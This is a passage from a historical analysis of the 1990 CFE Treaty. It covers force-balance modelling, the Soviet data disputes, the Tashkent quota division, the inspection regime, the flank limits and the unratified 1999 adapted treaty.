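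The estimate mattered because officials had long believed that NATO needed about 40 divisions. In *Analysis and the CFE Treaty*, a paper for the Senate, Davis (1991) recalled that this requirement would let NATO cut its forces by only about 5 per cent, even if the Pact accepted parity. If the minimum was instead 22 to 27 equivalent divisions, both sides could go about 30 per cent below the levels in NATO's first CFE proposal.

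The treaty probably kept NATO above this minimum. It allowed 7,500 active tanks in the central zone, slightly fewer than the 8,000 in the RAND estimate, but NATO could also have drawn on the American tanks in storage and on forces from Britain and France. The comparison is loose, because the treaty counted tanks where they were in peacetime, while RAND counted them where they would fight. A second treaty that halved the ceilings would probably have left NATO below the minimum.

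### Simulating the fighting

A dynamic model tracks each side's losses as a battle goes on. The Budget Office had included one in *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance* (1988), which also compared static force ratios and described three scenarios for a war in Central Europe. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published the best-known equations for such models during the First World War. In his model of aimed fire, each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units still shooting.

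Suppose an attacker has A divisions and a defender has D, and prepared positions make each defending division e times as effective as an attacking one. A² − eD² stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, the attacker wins with √(A² − eD²) divisions left.

If six divisions attack two in a sector and e is 3, the calculation is 36 − (3 × 4) = 24, so the attacker wins with about 4.9 divisions left. If two more defending divisions reach prepared positions before the battle, the calculation becomes 36 − (3 × 16) = −12, and the defender wins with two of its four divisions left. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why a few days' warning could matter more than a modest change in the total number of divisions.

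They also show that such a model leaves out the length of the front. If both sides are halved, to three attacking divisions against one, the attacker again wins with 82 per cent of its force intact. The model therefore gives the same answer for large and small armies, and an analyst cannot use it to find out whether a small army is too thin to hold its line.

Epstein had rejected Lanchester's equations in earlier work, and in *Conventional Force Reductions* (1990) he used his own dynamic model. He found that NATO's security would improve with the Pact's unilateral cuts, again with the CFE treaty, and further if a second agreement brought both sides down to equal levels 50 per cent lower. He thought this last gain would be large enough for the United States to make additional cuts on its own without endangering NATO.

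In RAND's simulation, a force spread too thinly could suffer a breakthrough even against an enemy of equal size. Davis and colleagues ran it with as few as 18 equivalent divisions a side. With a third of them in reserve, NATO would have had about one division for every 62 km of front. Even then, it could hold near the border in favourable scenarios. In others, it had to give up ground for a time, bring forces from quieter sectors and counterattack. Moving even a modest number of units towards the threatened sectors before the war began could prevent an early breakthrough.

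Epstein and the RAND analysts therefore both thought deep cuts could be safe. Davis and colleagues at RAND thought this depended on whether NATO changed how it planned to fight and whether the two sides' forces were still equal when the war started. If the Pact mobilised faster, it might attack with an advantage of 1.5:1 even though the treaty gave both sides the same total. It could then have a local advantage of 3:1 or 4:1 in three or four corps sectors instead of one or two.

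The earlier example of 18 divisions a side on nine sectors gives much the same result. In that example, the attacker put six divisions against two in one sector and averaged 1.5 in each of the others. With 27 divisions, it could put six in each of three sectors and still average 1.5 in the rest, so NATO's reserves would have to deal with three possible breakthroughs at once.

Davis and colleagues found that this danger was easy to miss in a simulation that used only the most likely assumptions, which normally meant that NATO would respond promptly to warning and command its forces well. Varying those assumptions could change the results dramatically. Davis argued more generally that a war's outcome depends on scores of factors, including leadership and the choice of strategy, and that analysts should test a wide range of scenarios instead of looking for a best estimate. This is a good reason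 to be cautious about any single result, including Epstein's finding of steady improvement and RAND's figure of 27 divisions.

### Whether smaller equal armies are safer

Davis called parity "no panacea", because many defenders had lost wars against enemies of equal strength. He also did not think that smaller armies were necessarily more dangerous. Well above the operational minimum, a defender can hold a continuous line. Somewhat below it, the result depends much more on how quickly each side moves and how well it commands its forces. At very low levels, below what he called the offensive minimum, an attacker might win the first battles but could probably not turn them into a lasting victory. On this view, the danger is greatest at intermediate force levels, so a government planning deep cuts has to consider the stages along the way as well as the final number.

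Below the operational minimum, NATO would have needed mobile forces that could counterattack. Davis and colleagues pointed out that most supporters of non-offensive defence instead favoured light, dispersed units. But a small army that cannot cover its whole border must move quickly and retake lost ground, which takes many of the weapons an invader would use. Deep cuts might therefore make it harder to distinguish defensive armies from offensive ones, while reducing the damage either could do.

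Davis wanted to make low force levels safer by restricting what an attacker needed most. He and his colleagues suggested cutting bridging equipment, excess stocks of artillery ammunition near the front and perhaps mobile air defences, which would protect an advancing column from aircraft. They also wanted to ban preparations for an attack, such as raising too many units to high readiness at once. The treaty limits bridge-layers in active units but not ammunition or air defences.

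The treaty also departs from his advice by limiting attack helicopters and thinly armoured personnel carriers, though at levels that hardly constrained NATO. He had warned against severe limits on both, because they help a defender move quickly and are very vulnerable behind enemy lines.

Mobilisation was harder to control. Davis and colleagues wanted "dynamic parity", meaning equal forces in Central Europe on each day as both sides mobilised. The treaty guarantees only equal ceilings on equipment, and its limit on active units counts a tank waiting for reservists the same as one in a fully manned regiment, which can fight much sooner. The RAND team proposed limiting the combined number of active and quickly available reserve forces. NATO could also have protected itself by leaving more American troops in Europe, storing more equipment there or paying for faster transport, but each would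 have reduced the savings from disarmament.

The team also warned that the Baltic Military District should be in the same subzone as the other Soviet districts likely to send reinforcements to Central Europe. The negotiators put it there, so Moscow could not use the district to hold additional active forces close to the front.

Analysts had never agreed on the value of reserves. Posen had assumed that Soviet reserve divisions would arrive slowly, and Davis placed him among the optimists, with Epstein, John Mearsheimer and William Kaufmann. According to Davis, these writers used methods familiar since the 1970s but chose different data and assumptions. A limit on active forces would remove most of the danger if reserve divisions were slow and poorly trained, but the Soviet Union would lose less by sending its active units home if the reserves could fight well after a few weeks.

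In 1990 the Congressional Budget Office compared five ways of reducing US forces. Making only the cuts required by a treaty would have saved $9 billion in the long run, in 1990 dollars. Two options with larger cuts would each have saved $43 billion but left the Army better able to expand again. One relied on cadres (skeleton units that recruits can fill in a crisis) and the other on a larger number of reserves. Either would have made sense only if the government expected enough warning to fill the cadres or mobilize the reserves.

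### Warning time after the Soviet withdrawals

By 1989, American intelligence agencies could observe how the Soviet Union was reorganising its forces instead of having to assume it. The National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989) found that about half the promised reduction in Eastern Europe was complete by 1 September. As many as 2,800 of the 5,300 tanks due to leave had gone, as had two assault-crossing units. Once the withdrawals were complete, the Soviet Union would have 24 divisions there instead of 30.

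Each division that stayed was also replacing a tank regiment with a regiment of infantry in armoured vehicles, which left it with two fewer tank battalions. But artillery battalions were growing from 18 guns to 24, and the new structure might require about 2,000 more troop carriers. The Council concluded that even a large increase in infantry would not fully make up for the lost tanks.

The Council expected a smaller standing force "optimized for defense" but still capable of smaller offensives. This force would probably be unable to break through NATO's defences without mobilising first, and a deep offensive into Western Europe would require "massive and lengthy mobilization". The Council did not say how many days mobilisation would take, and it did not know how ready the remaining units would be or whether their structure would change again. It still distinguished between attacks of different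 sizes more clearly than a force ratio could. Soviet commanders might still have been able to seize a limited area at short notice, even if they could no longer expect to reach the Rhine.

This estimate predates both the treaty and the collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe, which lengthened the warning time much further. Davis described the countries between the Soviet Union and Germany as a buffer. Moscow would now have to prepare its divisions and send them through hostile former allies' territory along vulnerable supply routes, while Western aircraft attacked them. He thought his report with Robert Howe, *Planning for Long-Term Security in Central Europe* (1990), was probably the first to discuss this buffer in detail.

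The Budget Office agreed that Soviet forces might have to fight their way through Poland, Czechoslovakia or Hungary, or at least leave troops behind to guard their supply lines. Forces from beyond the Urals would have had to travel more than 1,500 miles (about 2,400 km) to reach NATO's eastern border. General John Galvin, NATO's supreme commander, expected that the Soviet Union would need months to mobilise and train troops with the equipment it kept beyond the Urals.

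By late 1991 the Senate committee expected "months or years rather than days" of warning before any serious offensive, according to *Inspections and Verification*. In Thomson's 1988 scenarios, the Pact had prepared for as little as five days. Even with the longer warning, NATO's defences might still not be ready in time, because NATO would need part of it to rebuild its own forces. The United States planned to cut its troops in Europe from 326,000 to 150,000 by 1995 and its army divisions there from more than five to two. NATO also had more territory to defend after German unification, and under the settlement with Moscow only German troops could be stationed in the former East Germany.

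### What the Senate credited to the treaty

In its ratification report, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee concluded that the treaty's original purposes "have been achieved". It said the ceilings, once in effect, would remove the capacity of either alliance, or any government, to launch a large offensive with little warning. This went further than the 1989 intelligence estimate, in which the Soviet Union would retain some capacity for smaller attacks. Both assessments can be true because a limited attack does not require the forces needed for a theatre-wide offensive. The committee's conclusion therefore does not show that the treaty had made every surprise attack impossible.

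The committee supported its case with simple totals for the whole treaty area, in which a tank, a personnel carrier and a helicopter each count as one weapon. In January 1989 the Pact had about 2.7 times as many limited weapons as NATO, and the Soviet Union alone had about twice as many. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union's national entitlements come to 52,975 weapons, against 78,800 for NATO, a ratio of 0.67:1. These totals show a larger original Soviet lead than the Budget Office's weighted scores do, but both methods put NATO well ahead after the reductions.

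The committee credited only part of this change to the treaty, which it wrote had to some extent been "overtaken by the events" of the previous 18 months. The Soviet Union was already withdrawing from Eastern Europe under agreements with individual governments, and the break-up of the Warsaw Pact had made a coordinated attack on the West impossible. Fewer weapons would also be destroyed under the treaty than officials had predicted. In 1990 they had expected the Soviet Union to destroy some 100,000 items, but it had since moved so much equipment beyond the Urals that the required reduction was only about 23,000.

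During the negotiations, the West's main public aim had therefore changed from removing the Pact's offensive capability to making the Soviet departure legally binding. James Baker told senators that a government could unilaterally reverse a unilateral withdrawal. The treaty set a general limit on the size of forces west of the Urals where there would otherwise have been none, so a large build-up there by the Soviet Union or a successor state would be a violation. Other countries would have inspection rights and annual data to help them detect it.

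James Woolsey, the chief American negotiator, made a more modest claim in his closing statement, *CFE Treaty Called "Some Reasonable and Decent Fences"*. He compared the limits to fences that would keep a country from straying "as quickly or as far" if it fell into zeal or tyranny. His claim fits the modelling studies better than the committee's claim that the capability would be gone. The collapse of the Pact did more than the treaty to rule out an attack in 1991, but the treaty made any government's attempt to regain the means for one slower and easier to notice.

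## The data dispute and the reductions, 1990 to 1996

The 22 signatories had to declare what they owned before anyone could work out how much each country had to destroy. On 18 November 1990, the day before the signing in Paris, their delegates stacked data books on long tables in Vienna's Hofburg Palace and collected one another's. Lynn Hansen, an American negotiator, remembered the "aura of a bazaar", according to the US inspection agency's official history, published by the Federation of American Scientists. Within days, several Western governments suspected that the Soviet figures were far too low.

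### The declared holdings

| Category | Ceiling for each group | Eastern group | Over the ceiling | NATO | Over the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 33,191 | 13,191 | 25,091 | 5,091 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 42,949 | 12,949 | 34,453 | 4,453 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 26,953 | 6,953 | 20,620 | 620 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 8,372 | 1,572 | 5,939 | None |
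| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,701 | None | 1,736 | None |

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years*, NATO accepted larger cuts than the table implies, including 5,949 tanks (858 more) and 2,334 artillery pieces (1,714 more). These differences exactly match the entitlements that its members had left unclaimed. In all, the eastern group had to remove 34,665 weapons and NATO 12,914.

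*Inspections and Verification* reports that about 10,000 of the roughly 12,000 ground weapons NATO had to remove were East German equipment, which Germany had inherited in October 1990. The United States did not have to destroy anything, because the treaty let it give surplus weapons to allies that scrapped older ones. It planned to transfer 1,993 tanks this way. Most of its surplus was to go to Turkey, Greece, Spain and Portugal. These transfers moved tanks away from Central Europe, as the regional limits were meant to do, but they also gave the southern allies better tanks. Bulgaria, which had to give up about 940 tanks, had misgivings about its military balance with Turkey.

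Neither group had to give up any attack helicopters to meet the ceiling. The eastern group could have added 299 and NATO 264. NATO was also 861 combat aircraft below its limit.

### Equipment beyond the Urals

According to Soviet figures, the Soviet Union had 41,580 tanks in the treaty area in July 1988 and 20,694 when it signed the treaty. Its artillery fell by two-thirds in the same figures, from 42,400 pieces to 13,828. American officials told President Bush that the new Soviet declaration might leave out between 20,000 and 40,000 weapons of all kinds.

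Soviet diplomats answered that the army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks since 1989 and had sent thousands more beyond the Urals, outside the treaty area. Shevardnadze had listed the transfers in a letter to Baker on 13 October. Later evidence largely supported this explanation. In January 1991 American intelligence agencies reduced their estimate of the discrepancy to between 2,000 and 3,000 weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The agencies had found the equipment hard to track as it left because much of it came from disbanded units or covered storage.

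The Soviet Union gave the totals in June 1991. Between January 1989 and the signing, it had moved 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured combat vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces east of the Urals, according to the Soviet government's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991). It had moved more tanks than the 13,150 it was entitled to keep in Europe. Units in the eastern Soviet Union had received 8,000 of the tanks, and the other 8,400 were in storage.

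Moscow attributed the transfers to its unilateral cuts, its withdrawal from Eastern Europe and its new defensive doctrine. The transfers broke no rule, since the treaty was not yet signed. Douglas Hogg, a British minister, accepted in Hansard (1991) that they were "not illegal" but objected to a "potentially threatening stockpile" just outside the treaty's area of application.

The move served part of the mandate, since tanks in Siberia were no use for a surprise attack. But unlike destroyed tanks, they could return for a longer campaign. A government can meet a limit on weapons in one region by either moving them out or destroying them, and if it may want them again, it has good reason to move them.

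### Divisions reassigned to the navy

The data books also showed that the Soviet High Command had transferred three motor rifle divisions, which combine armoured infantry with tanks, from the army to naval command. It had assigned other vehicles to the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the country's land-based nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union counted none of this equipment towards its limits, although it was still in the treaty area.

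| Organisation | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Soviet reason for not counting them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence forces | 813 | 972 | 846 | Naval forces |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | Naval forces |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | Internal security |

Marshal Yazov, the defence minister, defended the transfers when James Woolsey flew to Moscow in December 1990. He said the equipment might belong in a future treaty on naval forces, but not in this one. He had some basis for saying so, since the 1989 mandate had excluded naval forces. Woolsey replied that the United States would accept the Soviet position "over my dead body". In February 1991 the Soviet Union submitted corrected data that still left the weapons out, and Baker announced that the president would not send the treaty to the Senate.

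The other 21 signatories rejected the Soviet reading. The treaty's counting rules cover weapons on land in the treaty area, with a short list of exemptions. The US government found no support for the Soviet claim in the text or the negotiating record, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*. The separate declaration on 430 land-based naval aircraft also counts against the claim, since the parties would hardly have needed it if assigning a weapon to the navy had been enough to exempt it.

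The navy's 933 tanks were only about 7 per cent of the Soviet entitlement, but the precedent of exempting them could have undone the treaty. If Yazov's interpretation had been accepted, the General Staff could have exempted any division by changing its chain of command. This would have left a greater risk of surprise attack than the transfers beyond the Urals did, because the divisions would have stayed in Europe with their crews and equipment.

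The Soviet Union had a better case for the rocket forces' vehicles. They helped guard nuclear weapons, so they arguably fell under the exemption for internal security forces. American officials also worried about the security of those weapons if the Soviet Union became less stable.

### The settlement of June 1991

General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, brought a compromise to Washington in late May, and the signatories accepted it in Vienna on 14 June. The navy could keep its tanks, but they would count towards the Soviet entitlement. The Soviet government's legally binding *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) required the rest of the Soviet forces to stay below the national entitlement by the number of weapons held by the coastal defence forces and naval infantry. The Soviet Union also had to reduce its holdings by another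 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces, equal to the numbers it had failed to count.

The Soviet Union had to eliminate half of the 933 tanks inside the treaty area. American lawyers pointed out that half was 466.5, and the Soviet negotiators, who thought it "absurd" to destroy half a tank, agreed to 467. The Soviet Union could meet part of its obligation on armoured vehicles by converting 753 MT-LB carriers. Workers removed the seats along one side and welded in ammunition racks, which made each vehicle a "look-alike" exempt from the treaty's limits.

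The rocket forces could keep up to 1,701 armoured personnel carriers outside the ceilings, but no tanks, artillery or infantry fighting vehicles.

The drafters referred to weapons "in the Treaty-limited categories", which avoided the question of whether the treaty had limited the navy's tanks, so neither government had to admit that it had been wrong. The Soviet statement provided that from then on all such weapons on land in the area would count "irrespective of assignment" unless a document specifically exempted them. The American analysis described this as in many ways the statement's most important provision. It closed the gap that Yazov had tried to use, and it was easy to enforce because the tanks were still where inspectors could find them.

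The Western governments had no comparable claim on equipment that had left before the signing, so they accepted a political pledge for the weapons beyond the Urals. Moscow promised to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured combat vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces there by the end of 1995, about a quarter of what it had moved. Foreign inspectors could not watch, but Moscow promised to provide enough "visible evidence" for satellites to confirm the results.

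The Soviet Union also promised not to store the transferred weapons "in sets for military formations" and to keep tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery apart. Soviet reservists would first have had to assemble a division's equipment from separate stores, whereas American soldiers could collect ready-made sets from the POMCUS depots in Germany. The pledge therefore lengthened the warning time even for weapons Moscow was free to keep.

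### Dividing the Soviet quota at Tashkent

The Warsaw Pact disbanded in July 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December. The treaty still assigned 13,150 tanks to the Soviet Union, within the group of former Pact members.

Eight Soviet successor states had territory in the treaty area. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania also had Soviet forces on their soil, but they regarded these as an occupying army and refused to join the treaty. In October 1991 the parties had agreed that Soviet weapons in the Baltic states would still count towards the Soviet limits.

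In January 1992 Russia argued that it alone needed to ratify the treaty, and it claimed two-thirds of the former Soviet ground weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Second Crisis* reports that the other republics, above all Ukraine, refused to accept this. Their position was strong because 67 per cent of the tanks on Soviet territory in the treaty area had been outside Russia when the treaty was signed. The eight states agreed on a division in Tashkent, Uzbekistan, on 15 May 1992.

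| State | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Combat aircraft | Attack helicopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 6,400 | 11,480 | 6,415 | 3,450 | 890 |
| Ukraine | 4,080 | 5,050 | 4,040 | 1,090 | 330 |
| Belarus | 1,800 | 2,600 | 1,615 | 260 | 80 |
| Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia, each | 220 | 220 | 285 | 100 | 50 |
| Moldova | 210 | 210 | 250 | 50 | 50 |
| Kazakhstan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
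| Total | 13,150 | 20,000 | 13,175 | 5,150 | 1,500 |

Russia got two-thirds of the aircraft but less than half of the tanks and artillery. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreement on the Principles and Procedures for the Implementation of the Treaty* (1992) sets out how the eight states also divided the smaller allowances, including those for active bridge-layers and the navy's weapons. Of the 813 coastal defence tanks, 542 went to Russia and 271 to Ukraine, which looks like two divisions for Russia and one for Ukraine.

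The totals stayed the same, but the division limited the strongest eastern country far more than the one-third rule had. Russia's limit of 6,400 tanks was less than half of what that rule allowed. NATO's members were together entitled to three times as many tanks as Russia, the same ratio that NATO had complained of in 1988, though the comparison leaves out Russian stocks beyond the Urals.

National limits work only if every weapon has an owner who accepts responsibility for it. The successor states had promised that their reductions would add up to the Soviet obligation, but the figures they submitted in December 1992 were 1,789 tanks and 819 armoured combat vehicles short. Armenia and Azerbaijan, at war over Nagorno-Karabakh, both reported more weapons than their quotas allowed but declared nothing to reduce. They wanted credit for weapons lost in battle, which the treaty did not allow.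 Irregular forces held other weapons in the region, and departing Russian troops had left behind wrecks that nobody would claim. By November 1994 the shortfall had fallen to 539 tanks but risen to 1,394 armoured combat vehicles.

### How the parties checked one another

The parties began to apply the treaty on 17 July 1992. It formally entered into force on 9 November, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993).

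Verification started from each country's own account of its forces. Every December, each country had to tell the others where its regiments, independent battalions and depots were and what weapons each one held. If a unit's holdings changed by more than 10 per cent, the country had to report the change within five days. It also had to give 42 days' notice of permanent changes.

Under the treaty, an "object of verification" was any unit holding weapons that the treaty limited, or any storage, repair, training or reduction site. The other parties could inspect a set percentage of these declared objects, and the host could not refuse.

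| Period | Inspections, as a share of declared objects | With 900 objects |
|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20% | 180 |
| Three years of reductions | 10% a year | 90 a year |
| Next 120 days | 20% | 180 |
| Afterwards, without time limit | 15% a year | 135 a year |

The Soviet Union had about 900 objects of verification, although its negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, had told other delegations in October 1990 to expect 1,600. NATO had wanted to base inspection quotas on territory and quantities of equipment but had accepted the Soviet preference for counting units. A unit stopped counting as an object when the Soviet army sent its weapons east, so the transfers reduced both the inspections Moscow had to accept and the weapons it had to destroy. With 1,500 objects, it would have had to accept 300 inspections rather than 180 in the first 120 days. At Tashkent, the successor states promised not to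 let the combined quota for that period fall any further.

Up to nine inspectors visited a site, with cameras, binoculars and tape measures, and compared what they counted with the declaration. The Senate committee cited experts who regarded an excess of about 20 per cent as militarily significant. They estimated that seven inspections would reveal it with about 75 per cent confidence and eleven with 90 per cent, according to the Federation of American Scientists. These figures are close to what a simple formula gives. If one declared site in five has hidden weapons, the chance that at least one of n random inspections finds them is:

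1 − 0.8ⁿ

This comes to 79 per cent for seven inspections and 91 per cent for eleven. If a country cheated at only one site, random visits at the long-term rate would have about a 15 per cent chance of finding it in a year.

But a country that cheated carefully would hide weapons somewhere it had not declared. The treaty therefore provides for challenge inspections, in which a team names an area and asks to see it. At first these could make up 15 per cent of a country's inspection quota, and later 23 per cent. The host may refuse, but must then give reasonable assurance that the area contains no weapons limited by the treaty. The navy's units were open only to challenge inspections, but Soviet negotiators had conceded that systematic refusals would breach the June 1991 settlement.

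Judging by the American record, states made little use of this right. Between July 1992 and March 1996, the United States led 116 inspections of declared sites and only 16 challenge inspections, according to a table from the Federation of American Scientists. Satellites may have given the United States little reason for suspicion. It may also have hesitated to reveal what its satellites could see. The Senate committee had expected this to be a problem when the United States pressed allies to act on its intelligence.

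Eastern states could also inspect one another, up to five times a year each. The Senate committee had worried that Moscow's former allies might use 25 of the inspections of Soviet sites and leave fewer for NATO. From 1994 Western inspectors could join these eastern teams, so the visits gave NATO extra information.

Countries could watch weapons being destroyed as often as they liked, because no quota applied, and the host again had no right to refuse. Inspectors recorded serial numbers or marked the equipment before destruction began, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This made it hard to count one wreck twice or to substitute a different weapon for the one on the list. Inspectors could stay for the whole reduction period and three days after, but this was usually not worth the expense.

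Any party could raise a discrepancy in the Joint Consultative Group, the treaty's standing committee in Vienna. The group decided by consensus and had no power to punish anyone, so governments would have had to deal with a serious breach themselves.

### What the parties destroyed

By November 1994, the parties had made more than 70 per cent of their reductions, or about 35,000 weapons, when the treaty required 60 per cent. IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, found that the Western countries were moving faster than the Eastern ones. Disarmament Diplomacy's *ACDA Fact Sheet on CFE Treaty* (1996), which reprints figures from the American arms control agency, reports that the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons by the end of the reduction period in November 1995. That is close to the required total, which was 47,579 weapons under the 1990 declarations and another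 3,738 under the June 1991 settlement. The fact sheet also reports some 2,300 on-site inspections.

Holdings fell by more than that, dropping by 64,854 weapons from July 1992 to November 1995, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Both groups ended below every ceiling. NATO's holdings fell by 27,372, more than twice its obligation, presumably in part because departing American units took equipment home.

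Some weapons left the count without being destroyed. By 1991 the Soviet Union said it had converted 8,900 MT-LB carriers into look-alikes. Czechoslovakia used the exemption for weapons awaiting export. In the three months after the signing, it sharply increased its planned exports to some 5,560 weapons, equivalent to nearly half of all the weapons it had declared in November. The planned exports included about 300 T-72 tanks for Syria. Other parties, including the United States, questioned whether exports on this scale were consistent with the "normal practices" that the treaty required.

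These cases show the drawback of a limit tied to a category of equipment. A converted carrier transports fewer soldiers into an assault, and an exported tank cannot be used to attack anyone in Europe, so both changes reduced offensive capability there. But the carrier could still haul ammunition for an offensive, and Syria would have had 300 more tanks.

Most states were in compliance when the ceilings took effect in November 1995. Russia was within its overall limits but had too many weapons in the flank zone, as *CFE Treaty* notes.

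Russia also failed to keep the Soviet pledge on weapons beyond the Urals. It did little there in 1992 and 1993 and not much more in the next two years. Six weeks before the deadline, General Dmitri Kharchenko told the Joint Consultative Group that Russia could not afford to finish and asked for an extension to December 1998. He said the remaining equipment was no threat because weather and neglect had made it useless.

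Six months later the other parties accepted a new Russian declaration with a deadline of 2000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*. Russia would display weathered tanks and armoured vehicles with their hatches and engine covers open, and would invite foreign experts to examine them, at the experts' own expense, before scrapping. These visits at least let outsiders test Kharchenko's claim, which they could not have done with satellites alone. Russia had found the money to meet its overall ceilings west of the Urals, where the reductions were legally binding and foreign inspectors could watch them, so cost alone does not explain the shortfall.

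## From the flank dispute to the treaty's collapse, 1993 to 2026

When the ceilings took effect in November 1995, Russia was within its overall limits but over those for the flank zone, where it was fighting a war. The other parties agreed to redraw the zone to accommodate Russia, and in 1999 they all signed a new version of the treaty, which NATO's members never ratified. Russia stopped applying the original treaty in 2007 and withdrew from it in 2023. By then it had invaded Georgia and Ukraine, which tested the 1989 mandate more severely than any of the simulations had.

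### Chechnya and the flank limits

The 1990 treaty allowed the Soviet Union 1,850 tanks in active units in the flank zone. When the successor states divided this allowance, Moldova, Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia together received 870 tanks, Ukraine 280 and Russia 700. Russia's limit on armoured combat vehicles in active units was even tighter, at 580 for the Leningrad and North Caucasus military districts combined, an area that runs from the Arctic coast to the Caucasus mountains.

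Graef notes in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that the flank limits now cut through the territory of both Russia and Ukraine and made it harder for them to move their forces. In September 1993 President Boris Yeltsin asked Western leaders to lift the limits. The North Caucasus, once in the Soviet interior, now lay on Russia's southern border, next to two countries with wars on their territory.

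In December 1994 Russia sent its army into Chechnya, a republic in the North Caucasus that had declared independence. An army fighting in towns and mountains mainly needs armoured carriers, to move infantry and guard convoys, and the flank limit restricted these more than any other weapon. To send all 580 permitted carriers south, Russia would have had to leave the Leningrad district with none. The clause on temporary reinforcements would have added 241 vehicles, and the exemption for internal security forces did not cover tanks or artillery. The Russian government therefore chose to send the army it thought it needed rather than keep to the limit.

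Limits on numbers are meant to reassure a country's neighbours, whatever that country intends. Few people thought these troops were about to attack Turkey, but a large Russian force in the Caucasus gave Georgia and Azerbaijan good reason to worry. Kyiv Post claims that Russia was "never in compliance" with the flank limits. That was true in November 1995, but "never" may be too strong for the years after the parties relaxed the limits.

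### What the 1996 flank document changed

The parties settled the dispute at their first review conference, on 31 May 1996. They removed several Russian regions and Ukraine's Odesa region from the flank zone and kept the old limits for the rest, so Russia had the same allowance for a smaller area. They added new limits in the removed regions to prevent an unlimited build-up there. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 gives the figures.

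| Limit in the 1996 document | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, until 31 May 1999 | 1,897 | 4,397 | 2,422 |
| Russia, after that date | 1,800 | 3,700 | 2,400 |
| Ukraine, Odesa region | 400 | 400 | 350 |

The Russian figures fit only the flank zone as drawn in 1990. Antena 3 applies them to the whole area from the Atlantic to the Urals, where Russia's limit was 6,400 tanks. Russia's original allowance in the flank zone, including equipment in storage, was 1,300 tanks and 1,380 armoured combat vehicles. The limit on tanks rose by about 40 per cent and the limit on armoured combat vehicles rose to 2.7 times its original level, which matches what the army was using in Chechnya.

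The parties had in effect changed the limit to match Russia's existing deployments. This set a poor precedent because it taught Russia that it could break a limit first and renegotiate it later. The alternative might have been worse, since Russia could have left the treaty and abandoned the ceilings and inspections it was observing everywhere else.

Ukraine approved the document with the reservation that the new limits did not mean it consented to Russian equipment on its territory. Russia still had a fleet and naval infantry in Crimea.

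### The adapted treaty of 1999

Redrawing one zone did not change the treaty's basic structure, which divided Europe between two alliances even though only one still existed. In December 1996 NATO decided to open accession talks with interested countries, including former members of the Warsaw Pact. Negotiations to adapt the treaty began in early 1997, and the parties signed the adapted version in Istanbul in November 1999, at a summit of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the successor to the CSCE.

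As Graef describes it, the adapted treaty abolished the two groups and replaced the concentric zones with national and territorial ceilings. A national ceiling limits the weapons a country owns in the treaty area, while a territorial ceiling limits the ground weapons inside its borders, whoever owns them. If a country with a territorial ceiling of 1,000 tanks keeps 800 of its own at home, its allies may station up to 200 more there. For them to bring in 300, the country would have to move 100 of its own out.

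Under this system, a country could change alliances without changing the treaty's limits. Poland's limits would have been the same inside NATO as outside it, and NATO could not have used Polish membership to assemble a large army on Poland's border with Belarus. Any OSCE country could also join the treaty. The treaty allowed foreign troops in a country only with the host's explicit advance consent or a UN Security Council resolution.

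Territorial ceilings protect against an attacker that must assemble its forces in another country, as the Soviet Union had done in East Germany. They do much less against a large country that attacks from its own territory, because a single ceiling covers that whole territory. In 1999 this may have seemed a minor weakness, since the dangers people remembered came from armies stationed abroad.

### Two accounts of why it never entered into force

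Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine ratified the adapted treaty between 2000 and 2004, though Ukraine never formally deposited its ratification. No NATO member ratified it. At Istanbul, Russia had also promised to withdraw its remaining forces and weapons from Moldova and Georgia, and NATO's governments would not ratify the treaty until it had. Russia reduced its ammunition stocks in Moldova and signed a withdrawal agreement with Georgia in March 2006, but it still had troops in Moldova's breakaway region of Transnistria and in Georgia's breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia.

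Russia argued that NATO had invented the condition, since the promises made at Istanbul were politically binding but not part of the treaty, and Russia had met the treaty's own requirement by ratifying it. By 2004 six former Warsaw Pact members had joined NATO while still counting in the eastern group of the old treaty, where they were entitled to 6,850 tanks. Added to the 19,142 that NATO's members had claimed in 1990, this entitled the alliance to almost 26,000 tanks, about four times Russia's 6,400. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia had also joined NATO and had no limits, because they had never been parties to the treaty.

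Most NATO countries had far fewer tanks than they were allowed, so the 4:1 ratio overstates the danger to Russia. But in 1988 NATO had asked the Pact to judge it by rights and ceilings as well as intentions, and Russia could fairly ask for the same.

Each side's account of the other is accurate. NATO was blocking the adapted treaty, which would have answered most of Russia's complaint by abolishing the groups and letting the Baltic states join. Russia could have removed NATO's stated reason for blocking it by withdrawing a small number of troops. Those troops had too little equipment to affect the balance in Europe, so in purely military terms NATO gave up a great deal for very little. NATO was defending the rule of host consent, which matters most to countries too weak to expel an uninvited army. The wars that followed make its insistence on that rule look wiser than it may have seemed in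 2004, though they do not show that holding back ratification was a good way to defend it.

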